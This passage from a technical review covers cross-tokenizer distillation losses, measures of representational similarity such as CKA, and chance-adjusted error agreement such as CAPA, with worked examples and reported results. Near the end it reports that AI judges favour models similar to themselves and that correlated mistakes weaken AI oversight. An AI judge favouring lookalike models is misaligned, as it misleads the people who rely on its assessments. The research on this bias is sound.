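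Hou and colleagues then added a second loss for the unmatched spans, which penalised the squared difference between the two models' log probabilities. Accuracy in mathematics and coding fell in all 18 settings, by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. The gradients from the unmatched spans agreed weakly with those from the matched tokens, and sometimes pointed the opposite way. Training on the matched tokens alone also scored 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than *SimCT*, which also compares the models on short multi-token continuations.

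### Learned projections and span likelihoods

Dual-space distillation trains an attention layer to translate the student's internal representations to the teacher's token sequence and the teacher's to the student's. The loss uses a KL divergence to compare the resulting predictions. The quality of this translation limits the accuracy of the comparison, and the attention layer starts out untrained.

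Approximate Likelihood Matching (ALM), the method of Minixhofer and colleagues, needs no translation. It finds the spans between synchronization points and compares their probabilities. A full KL would need the probability of every possible continuation, so ALM reduces each prediction to two outcomes, this span or anything else. If the first model in the "unhappy" example is the teacher, the loss is

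$$0.20 \log\tfrac{0.20}{0.27} + 0.80 \log\tfrac{0.80}{0.73} = -0.060 + 0.073 = 0.013.$$

This number never exceeds the full KL, because merging outcomes hides how the models differ on each one. If two models both gave "unhappy" a probability of 0.20 but disagreed about everything else, the loss on this span would be zero, and ALM could detect the disagreement only on other texts. To reduce tokenization bias, ALM also multiplies each span's probability by the probability that a space or similar character comes next. This correction raised the average benchmark score from 54.1 to 55.5 in one test.

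Minixhofer and colleagues first used ALM with a model as its own teacher. The student was a copy whose main initial difference was a new tokenizer. Gemma 2 averaged 58.0 on seven benchmarks with its original tokenizer. With Qwen2's tokenizer, it averaged 55.1 after ALM and 51.6 after ordinary training on text. Llama 3.2 fell from 59.3 to 58.6 with ALM and to 55.7 without it. A new tokenizer lowers scores somewhat even when the teacher and student otherwise match, but the drop was much smaller with ALM.

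The gains were smaller with a real teacher. The teacher was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that specialised in mathematics, and the student was Gemma 2. Ordinary training on the same solutions, without teacher probabilities, brought the student to an average of 51.7% on two mathematics benchmarks, and adding ALM raised this to 53.3%. Dual-space distillation (50.3%) and an older method that pairs tokens by their spelling (49.8%) both scored lower than ordinary training.

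Span likelihoods helped with ALM but hurt in the experiments of Hou and colleagues. This may be because the losses had different formulas, or because ALM's students learned from fixed texts instead of their own rollouts. No experiment has separated these explanations.

### Exact scores from byte-pair encoding

Phan and colleagues rely on how byte-pair encoding, the method most tokenizers use, builds a vocabulary. It starts with single bytes and follows an ordered list of merges, each of which joins two existing tokens into a longer one. Stopping partway down the list gives a smaller vocabulary, and every token in the full vocabulary breaks down into tokens from the smaller one.

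This lets us correct the arithmetic example. Suppose that after "111+11=" the teacher gives the token "122" a probability of 0.9, the token "12" 0.05, and other tokens that start with "12" zero. Its text then begins with "12" with probability 0.95, of which 0.9 comes from "122". For a student that reads single bytes, the correct probability of "2" after "12" is 0.9/0.95 = 0.947, not zero. The calculation also works in reverse, since subtracting 0.9 from 0.95 recovers the 0.05 for the token "12".

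When the student's vocabulary consists of the first part of the teacher's merge list, the method only has to add probabilities, and running the teacher once per token gives the whole distribution exactly. For two unrelated vocabularies, the method first converts the teacher's predictions to bytes, then builds up the student's tokens by subtracting probabilities. The number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of merges, so Phan and colleagues follow only the most probable continuations up to the next space. Computing the probability of a single token this way takes about half a second, so scoring one response of 1,000 tokens would take more than eight minutes.

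The test of the approximate version used GSM8K, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 88.4%, as the teacher and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the student. Probabilities for up to five candidate tokens at a time were computed and stored before training. Each method in this table also included ordinary training on the example solutions.

| Training | Student's accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 52.3% |
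| Example solutions only | 47.9% |
| ULD | 48.2% |
| Dual-space distillation | 52.8% |
| ALM | 53.5% |
| Exact scoring, approximate version | 55.6% |

The order fits the idea that keeping more of the tokens' meaning helps. But the lead over ALM is only 2.1 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points because the test has only 1,319 problems. The best student also scored 33 points below its teacher. On a summarization task, the lead over ALM was smaller, 33.9 to 33.1, measured by word overlap with human summaries.

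The exact version can also save memory. Phan and colleagues cut the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-1.5B from about 151,000 tokens to 32,000, which reduced the model's memory by 12%, from 2.88 to 2.53 gigabytes. After distillation from the mathematics teacher, the smaller version scored 63.0% on GSM8K, compared with 58.1% for the original model. The full-vocabulary model reached 63.2% with the same training, so the improvement came from the teacher, and the smaller vocabulary lowered the score by only 0.2 percentage points.

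### Byte-prefix marginalization

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*, give the student a complete distribution with much less computation. They assign each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that it starts with. Suppose the teacher gives "unhappy" a probability of 0.5, "unhinged" 0.2 and "until" 0.3. If the student has the tokens "unh" and "until" but nothing longer that begins "unhappy" or "unhinged", its target is 0.7 for "unh" and 0.3 for "until". The probability of any teacher token that starts with no student token goes into a separate category, so the total remains 1.

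Wang and colleagues prove that the result is exact unless a student token spans several teacher tokens, which happened at less than 1% of positions. The proof assumes that the student's tokenizer always takes the longest token that fits. Byte-pair encoding doesn't always do so because it applies its merges in a fixed order, so the method is less exact than that figure suggests.

The rare exceptions can matter. The student in these experiments has a single token for the marker that ends its reasoning, while a teacher may need three. A simple mapping gives the student's token almost no probability, which teaches the student never to stop reasoning. Wang and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities of the teacher's three tokens, and they map all of the teacher's stop tokens to the one the student uses. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the share of competition answers that reached the length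 limit fell from 97% to 34%.

Qwen3.5-2B was trained on its own rollouts with three teachers and tested on six mathematics and coding benchmarks. Its average score before this training was 24.7%.

| | Qwen3-32B | GLM-Z1-9B | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own score | 67.4 | 63.0 | 65.4 |
| Student: ULD | 25.1 | 34.2 | 32.8 |
| Student: GOLD | 29.7 | 33.0 | 27.5 |
| Student: SimCT | 35.3 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
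| Student: training on the teacher's text | 33.8 | 34.9 | 26.4 |
| Student: byte prefixes, default loss | 35.8 | 38.6 | 33.8 |
| Student: byte prefixes, best loss | 39.0 | 41.5 | 38.7 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise a lead of 3.7 to 6.6 points, which they got with the best of three losses. For every teacher, that was the forward KL at each position. They tested each of the other methods only with its published settings. With the default loss, the lead was 0.5, 3.7 and 1.0 points for the three teachers.

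Closely matching the teacher's probabilities can also harm the student. In one run with the default loss, the share of the student's programs that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9%, while its performance in mathematics stayed the same. The drop came from indentation. Tokenizers have different tokens for runs of spaces, so the teacher's probabilities at these positions partly reflected how its tokenizer divides spaces, and the student learned this as a preference about how far to indent. Ignoring positions that contain only spaces or tabs, about 3.5% of the matched positions in code, prevented the drop, while ignoring the same number of random positions did not.

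### What each method costs

| Method | What it compares | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| ULD | probabilities by rank | sorting both vocabularies at every position |
| GOLD | shared tokens directly, the rest by rank | lining up the sequences, plus the sorting |
| Dual-space distillation | predictions after a learned translation | an extra attention step, which is expensive for long texts |
| ALM | the probability of each shared span | one pass through each model, but only one number per span |
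| Exact scoring, smaller vocabulary | every next token | one teacher run per token |
| Exact scoring, any vocabulary | a few chosen tokens | about half a second per token probability |
| Byte prefixes | every next token | a mapping that one computes once per pair of tokenizers |

Nearly all of these methods need the teacher's full distribution at each position, which commercial services rarely provide. ALM can work with just the probabilities of the tokens in the text, but only without its correction for tokenization bias.

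### Predicting a good teacher

These methods let a student learn from a teacher with a different tokenizer, but there is almost no evidence on whether their losses can identify a good teacher before training. The experiments keep the teacher and student fixed and vary the loss. No published study seems to have computed one of these losses for many teacher-student pairs before distillation and compared the values with the students' later scores.

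ULD and dual-space distillation look unsuitable. ULD can indicate perfect agreement between models that give their highest probabilities to opposite words, and dual-space distillation has no meaningful value until its translation has been trained. Exact scoring and byte prefixes come closest to the ordinary KL, so they probably share its main weakness of not showing which model is better.

Tokenizer similarity is easy to measure, but it doesn't look like a promising measure of compatibility either. Of the pairs Hou and colleagues studied, the one with the least shared vocabulary had the most tokens that matched one to one. The pair with the fewest matched tokens improved most, by 17.8 points compared with 5.9 for each of the others, though this may be because its student was a base model without instruction training. Of the three teachers Wang and colleagues tested, Qwen3-32B splits text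 most like the student and MiniMax-M2.7 least. Qwen3-32B was the best teacher with SimCT and the worst with ULD. With only three teachers, this could be partly chance, but it suggests that a measure of compatibility has to account for the training method.

Wang and colleagues also measured how close the students were to their teacher, GLM-Z1-9B, after training. The SimCT student's text was the easiest for the teacher to predict, at 0.155 bits per byte compared with 0.250 for the byte-prefix student, although the SimCT student was the least accurate of those they trained on rollouts. Its text had become repetitive, which made it easy to predict. Scoring the teacher's text with the student avoids this problem, and by this measure the byte-prefix student did best and the SimCT student worst. But the scores ranged only from 0.237 to 0.248 bits per byte, and ULD and GOLD were in the wrong order.

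## Comparing the models' internal representations

Before a language model outputs probabilities, each of its layers produces activations, a list of numbers for every token, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers can give two models the same texts and compare these lists. If they keep only one list per text, usually the one at the last token, the models can have different tokenizers. Researchers generally need models with open weights for this comparison, because commercial services rarely return activations.

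The usual way to compare two models' activations is to check whether texts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. Comparing the activations number by number doesn't work, because one model may have 1,536 per layer and another 3,584. Even when the widths are equal, the tenth activation in one model has no special connection to the tenth in the other.

### Two measures of similarity

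Let X be a table with one row for each of n texts and one column for each activation of the first model, and let Y be the same for the second model. After subtracting each column's average, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The formula is equivalent to making an n-by-n table of similarities between texts for each model and taking the cosine of the angle between the two tables. The models' widths therefore don't have to match. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if one rotates, reflects or reorders a model's activations, or multiplies all of them by the same number.

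Suppose a model has two independent, equally strong features. Over four texts, one takes the values (1, 1, −1, −1) and the other (1, −1, 1, −1). A second model has only the first feature. The numerator of CKA is 4² = 16 and the two norms in the denominator are 5.66 and 4, so CKA is 16/22.6 = 0.71.

Now suppose the second model keeps both features but makes the second feature ten times as large. CKA is again 0.71, although this model has lost no information and its next layer could undo the change. With 100 features instead of two, magnifying a single one enough would bring CKA down to 0.1. CKA can therefore change a great deal while a model's outputs stay the same. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) report that one can even set CKA to chosen values with hardly any effect on the outputs.

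Canonical correlation analysis avoids this problem. It finds the directions in which two sets of activations correlate most, and the average of those correlations is 1 whenever one set is an invertible linear transformation of the other. But when a model has more activations than there are texts, almost any two representations count as equivalent. Kornblith and colleagues objected to canonical correlation analysis partly for this reason when they introduced CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019).

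Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is simpler. It is the share of a text's k nearest neighbours (the other texts closest to it) that the two models have in common, averaged over all texts. With k = 5 and 201 texts, two unrelated models would share about 2.5% of their neighbours.

### High scores between unrelated models

A high CKA is harder to interpret than a high neighbour overlap because unrelated models can also have a high CKA. If two models each produced 4,096 purely random activations per text, their CKA on 200 texts would be about 0.95. With far fewer texts than activations, every text is almost equally far from every other in both models, and this shared pattern raises their CKA. Real activations vary in fewer independent directions, so the effect is smaller.

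The inputs can also raise the score, because two nearly identical photographs will have similar activations in almost any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, compared the first layers of image networks. Two networks with heavily randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99, while a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version had 0.95. When the researchers subtracted the part of each similarity table that was predictable from the inputs, the score fell to 0.43 for the randomised pair and 0.72 for the pretrained and fine-tuned pair, which is the expected order.

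### Similar probabilities without similar representations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models with nearly the same probabilities can still work differently inside, so comparing probabilities can't replace these measures.

Their theorem concerns the last layer. A language model computes the probability of token y after text x as

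$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x) \cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x) \cdot g(y')\big)},$$

where f(x) is the list of activations in the last layer and g(y) is a fixed vector for each token. If two models of this form always give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, then their activations are linear transformations of each other. The 2025 theorem is that this breaks down as soon as the probabilities are only nearly equal. However small a KL divergence one asks for, there are two models that close whose activations no linear transformation can match.

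The construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions, with the token vectors placed around a circle. The activations for each text point towards the token that should come next, so they form one cluster per token. The second model uses the same positions on the circle but assigns the tokens to them in a different order, and each cluster moves with its token. Both models still favour the same token for every text. Making the circle larger pushes that token's probability towards 1, so the models increasingly differ only in how they divide the small remaining probability among the other tokens. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the radius from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed near 0.001.

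A KL divergence can miss large differences in the probabilities of unlikely tokens because it weights each log ratio by the token's probability. Suppose one model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and the other gives them 0.999, 0.0001 and 0.0009. The KL is only 0.0018, although the probabilities of two of the three tokens differ by a factor of nine.

Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance in which improbable tokens count as much as probable ones. They take each token's log probability relative to a fixed comparison token, rescale it by how much it varies between texts, and measure how far the difference between the two models is from constant. They then repeat the calculation across tokens instead of texts and keep the largest value. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of representational dissimilarity that runs from 0 to 1 is at most 2Mε, where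 M is the number of activations. This bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two activations but about 0.0001 for the 4,096 of a typical language model. No experiment with that many activations has produced a distance close to that threshold.

The experiments used small classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers repeatedly trained the same network, which had only two activations in its last layer. The cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in another. These two networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. This shows that training can produce the reordering in the proof, though not that it does so when the KL is small, since the KL between these networks was 1.13. In the synthetic experiments, networks of different widths learned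 to classify points by their angle. Wider networks ended up closer to one another in the new distance and in their representations, so the theorem's worst case may be less common in large models.

### Students that learn the answers only

The theorem matters for teachers because off-policy distillation minimises a KL divergence, so a student could match its teacher's probabilities closely without acquiring its representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) tested this with classifiers in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. They trained some students to minimise the KL from the teacher and others to minimise the difference in logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. A small logit distance, unlike a small KL, guarantees similar last-layer representations. In the three-token example, the logit distance is 3.1, which is large for such a small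 KL.

| Task | Student's loss | Accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | KL | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Synthetic points | squared logit difference | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | KL | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | squared logit difference | 49.3% | 0.76 |

Much closer representations made almost no difference to accuracy, but they did matter for properties that the students weren't directly trained on. In a third task, with generated images of birds, the teacher's activations also contained information about details such as the colour of a bird's crest. The KL students classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but a simple classifier reading these details from their activations did little better than chance. With the best logit students, the simple classifier's accuracy was within 17 percentage points of its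 accuracy on the teacher.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students trained on images generalised better as their activations became more like the teacher's. But on language data, distilled students were often less similar to the teacher than students trained without a teacher.

### Testing the measures against behaviour

A measure of representations could still help predict how models behave. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tests 24 measures on 14 kinds of network and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests compare ten networks that differ only in their random seeds, and check whether pairs with less similar activations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. The other four create a known difference, for example by training some networks on true labels and others on random ones, and check whether the measure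 detects it.

No measure did well in every domain. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Even for language, its performance depended on what it was used to predict. Among BERT models (an older type of language model) trained to classify film reviews, CKA's rank correlation with differences in output probabilities was 0.48, while measures based on nearest neighbours reached 0.54 to 0.56. CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.06, so it helped predict whether two models would answer differently but not whether one was more accurate. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which reuses the benchmark to compare whole networks instead of single layers, also found that a measure's performance depends heavily on the task.

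These tests are easier in one respect than choosing a teacher or a judge, because the networks in the first two tests have the same architecture and training data. Candidate teachers differ in size, training data and later training, and any of these differences could change CKA without changing how well the teacher works.

### Models that agree in representation but not in answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared finished language models that do differ in these ways. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each of the 91 pairs of models, they computed CKA on the activations at the last token of each problem.

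The models' representations were more alike on problems that few models solved than on problems that many solved, which is the opposite of what we would expect if similar representations came from similar understanding. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern (0.645 against 0.584), so a quirk of CKA is unlikely to be the cause. The gap was about as large when the researchers added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. But it was negligible for common sense, and it reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics allows fewer ways to reach a right answer, but they didn't test this explanation.

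Pairs of models that gave different answers to a problem had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). CKA was 0.959 when both models were wrong and 0.897 when both were right. Using CKA to predict agreement on these problems would have been less accurate than guessing.

Much of the similarity between the models doesn't come from training. Versions with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models, so training made the models less similar.

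The claim that the models *reason* differently has weaker support. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it. The late layers prepare each model's output, so they could differ because the models phrase their answers differently. The paper also reports an average of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The averages evidently depend on which layers they include, so a CKA value means little unless the layers are specified.

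In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model would be right, then applied it to a second model. The classifier was correct 66% of the time, only three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions from the activations changed 1.5% to 5.5% of answers.

### Evidence that the similarity is useful

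Other researchers consider the shared structure real enough to build on. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between image networks approaches 1 as the networks get wider, starting with the early layers. Related language models of different sizes can also have very similar representations. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a student with half as many layers. With layers paired by relative depth, CKA was 0.9998 in the early layers, 0.967 in the middle and 0.790 near the end. Pairing layers by number instead lowered the last figure to 0.314, so a poor choice of layers can hide most of the similarity.

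A more demanding test is model stitching, which runs the first layers of one network, converts the activations with a small trained component and feeds them to the remaining layers of another. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) stitched together RWKV and Pythia, two language models of about 7 billion parameters with very different designs. They trained only the converter. The combined models wrote grammatical text, and one with five layers of Pythia followed by 27 of RWKV answered multiple-choice questions about as accurately as RWKV alone. None was as accurate as Pythia, and all became much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, which the converter's training hadn't covered. The two models had the same tokenizer, depth and width, and their original versions were trained on the same corpus, so less closely matched models would probably be harder to join.

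Stitching and CKA can also disagree about which networks are similar, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found for image classifiers. Stitching is more relevant to compatibility because it tests whether one model can use the other's activations. But it takes more work, since each pair of models needs its own converter.

In *Beyond Neural Incompatibility*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call aligned representations the key prerequisite for transferring knowledge between models of different sizes. Their method expresses a large Llama 2 model's activations as a mixture of directions that stand for vocabulary items, rebuilds that mixture in a smaller Llama 2 model, and trains the smaller model to match it layer by layer. This improved the smaller model more than copying parameters did. The result is evidence that creating alignment helps, but it doesn't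 show that models which are already similar make better pairs.

### Similarity measured before distillation

That requires both the similarity before training and the student's score afterwards. *Latent-MOPD* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing both. Its student had 1.5 billion parameters and learned by on-policy distillation from three teachers at a time, one each for mathematics, code and logic. One set of teachers had the same size and origin as the student, and the other consisted of separately developed models with 7 billion parameters. Before training, CKA between the student and the first set was high in most layers and fell slightly near the output. With the larger teachers, it dropped sharply in the middle layers.

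These are averages over the six benchmarks that both experiments used:

| | Related teachers, 1.5B | Separately developed teachers, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best teacher on each benchmark | 53.9 | 65.5 |
| Student before training | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| Student, trained on probabilities only | 52.6 | 40.7 |
| Student, trained on last-layer activations only | 47.6 | 34.4 |
| Student, trained on activations first, then probabilities | 54.6 | 43.5 |

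(The last row uses the final three layers for the related teachers and the final layer for the others, which were the default settings.)

The more similar teachers were weaker, but their student was far better. This is consistent with CKA predicting compatibility, but the comparison involves only two sets of teachers, which also differed in size and ancestry. One could have predicted the same result from ancestry alone, without measuring CKA. Fang and colleagues used CKA for another purpose, to decide which layers the student should imitate. With the related teachers, imitating the last three layers worked better than imitating all 28, even though CKA was higher in the earlier layers. The student probably has little left to learn from layers that already match its own.

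The image study *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students* (2025) is consistent with the main comparison. It found cases where larger teachers led to both lower CKA and worse students, but it measured similarity after distillation, when a low value may only mean that the student had learned little. *Compatibility Matters* (Wei, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance between last-layer activations to choose a teacher for each token. No published study seems to have measured CKA for many language-model teachers before training and then ranked the students.

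There seems to be no direct test of whether similar internal representations matter for reference models, and there is less reason to expect that they do. The reference penalty and the DPO loss depend on the reference only through its probabilities, so two references whose probabilities matched on every response would have the same effect on the policy, however different their activations were.

A judge also affects the other model only through its output. It needs to detect that model's mistakes, but in Usama and Chang's data, CKA was highest when both models were wrong. Their figures don't separate pairs that made the same mistake from pairs that made different ones, and that distinction matters most in choosing a judge.

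## Comparing the models' answers and mistakes

Counting how often two models give the same answers to the same questions is the simplest way to check whether they make the same mistakes, but the count is misleading because accurate models agree whenever both are right. If two models' mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions (0.9 × 0.9) when each is 90% accurate, but on only 25% when each is 50% accurate.

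### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this effect when they compared image classifiers with people. Their measure, error consistency, uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. The observed agreement c_obs is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their mistakes are unconnected, this share would be

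$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1 - a_1)(1 - a_2).$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If two models are each 90% accurate, their chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when the accuracies are equal, a score of 0.5 is what you would get if the second model copied half its results from the first and got the rest independently.

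In all three main experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, image networks were more consistent with each other than people were with each other. Error consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of the three experiments.

Error consistency counts different wrong answers as agreement, so two models that fail on the same half of the questions score 1 even if they never choose the same wrong option. It also ignores confidence. A model that gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 is almost identical to one that gives them 0.49 and 0.51, but error consistency counts their answers as a disagreement.

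### CAPA

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduced Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to close both gaps. CAPA keeps the ratio and changes the two quantities in it. For N multiple-choice questions, the observed agreement is

$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_x \sum_o p_1(o \mid x)\, p_2(o \mid x),$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the models give to option o of question x. This is how often the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities.

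The chance agreement starts from the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, written p̄₁ and p̄₂. It assumes that each model spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options. If every question has n options,

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1 - \bar{p}_1)(1 - \bar{p}_2)}{n - 1}.$$

(If the number of options varies, one averages 1/(n − 1) over the questions.) CAPA is then

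$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{\text{obs}} - c^p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c^p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

When probabilities aren't available, one can give the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. Here are two pairs of models scored this way on questions with four options:

| | Two models at 70% | Two models at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Both right by chance | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Same wrong option by chance | 0.03 | 0.003 |
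| Chance agreement | 0.52 | 0.813 |
| CAPA | 0.28/0.48 = 0.58 | 0.037/0.187 = 0.20 |

The more accurate pair agrees more often but has a much lower CAPA, because accuracy alone would produce most of that agreement. The two models that miss the same half of the questions but choose different wrong options now score 0.25 instead of 1.

Because CAPA includes probabilities, models that spread probability across several options score low even when they are identical. Suppose a model always gives one option a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, and its top option is right on 70% of questions. CAPA between this model and an exact copy is only 0.26. The version that uses only the chosen options gives 1, so both are worth computing.

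### KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence

One could also average the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the answer options. Jensen-Shannon divergence is a symmetric variant of KL that compares each distribution with the average of the two and has a fixed maximum.

| Measure | Adjusts for accuracy | Separates different mistakes | Uses probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement on answers | no | yes | no |
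| Error consistency | yes | no | no |
| KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence | no | yes | yes |
| CAPA | yes | yes | yes |

To see why the first criterion matters, suppose each model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. If the models' mistakes are unconnected, the average KL is 2.11 for two models at 70% accuracy and 0.82 for two at 90%. The more accurate pair is much more alike by this measure, although its mistakes are no more related. However, the divergences can be computed without an answer key.

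### Limits of the chance correction

The correction doesn't make scores comparable between pairs with very different accuracies. A model at 90% and one at 50% can both be right on at most 50% of questions and both wrong on at most 10%. Their error consistency therefore can't exceed 0.20, and with four options the choice-only version of CAPA can't exceed 0.25. A strong teacher and a weak student will score low even if the student repeats all the teacher's mistakes.

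CAPA's assumption that errors spread evenly over the wrong options is often false, because many questions have one tempting wrong answer. Suppose two models are each 70% accurate and make mistakes independently, but always choose the tempting option when they are wrong. They agree on 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of questions, and their CAPA is 0.13 rather than zero. Variation in difficulty also raises CAPA. If both models get every question right in an easy half of the test and 40% right in a hard half, CAPA is 0.25 even when their mistakes within the hard half are independent and evenly spread. A positive score therefore doesn't show that two models have a common origin or similar reasoning.

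Preferences for particular answer letters can also look like shared mistakes. Ali (2026) found in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that such a preference was the largest shared pattern across 24 models, apart from overall skill, but that the pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Rotating the options reveals the preference, because it follows the letter instead of the answer.

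Small tests give noisy scores. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for error consistency was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions, and it was widest for models that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They point out that the same concerns apply to CAPA.

CAPA also needs checkable answers. For short answers without options, a variant counts exact matches and assumes that independent models never produce the same wrong answer. No version exists for essays or long explanations, which is a serious limitation because references, teachers and judges often handle such text.

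### More capable models make more similar mistakes

The paper that introduced CAPA used it to compare 130 models from a public leaderboard on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and computed each model's average CAPA with the others in its group. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. This is a concern for AI oversight because the same paper found that judges favoured models similar to themselves and that students gained less from weaker supervisors that resembled them.

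Several checks make it less likely that the trend is an artefact:

- Each model's average included only models from other developers, so copies and close relatives can't explain the trend.
- CAPA was about the same on easy and hard questions, with only a slight increase on the hardest.
- The trend held in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which have at most 250 questions each.
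- Error consistency and the choice-only version of CAPA also rose.

The last check addresses two problems with CAPA itself. Stronger models may be more confident, which would raise CAPA, but the choice-only version doesn't use confidence, so this can't be the whole explanation. Stronger models may also be better at ruling out implausible options, which would concentrate their errors on the plausible ones. That can't be the whole explanation either, because error consistency doesn't depend on which wrong option a model chooses.

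Jensen-Shannon divergence showed no clear trend. That is odd because accurate models should be more similar on this measure even if their mistakes are unrelated. Perhaps growing confidence makes each remaining disagreement add more to the divergence, but the paper doesn't test this.

The cause of the trend is also unclear. It was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models, possibly because developers use similar instruction data. To test the role of architecture, the researchers compared two Falcon3 models with 7 billion parameters. One was a transformer, like most language models, and the other used an alternative design called Mamba. These are their CAPA scores on models of similar accuracy:

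| Pair | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |

The base models were most alike when they shared a developer, but the instruction-tuned models were most alike when they shared an architecture. There were too few models to tell which factor matters more.

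### Agreement when both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of shared correct answers by looking only at questions that both models got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong option.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 14,042 with four options |
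| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement if errors spread evenly | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above that baseline | 100% | 97.5% |

The baseline relies on the same assumption as CAPA, so some of the excess probably comes from tempting options. Differences between pairs are more informative, since every pair on a leaderboard answered the same questions. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models with the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture, with accuracy, size and other features held constant. Models of similar size also agreed more.

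Accuracy separately increased how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, two average models would do so on about 60% of the questions they both missed, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate would do so on about 74%. A shared developer added only 2.2 points on Helm. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 points, less than a shared architecture did. Whether accuracy or a shared origin matters more therefore depends on which models one compares.

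This measure can also reveal unexpected relationships between models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

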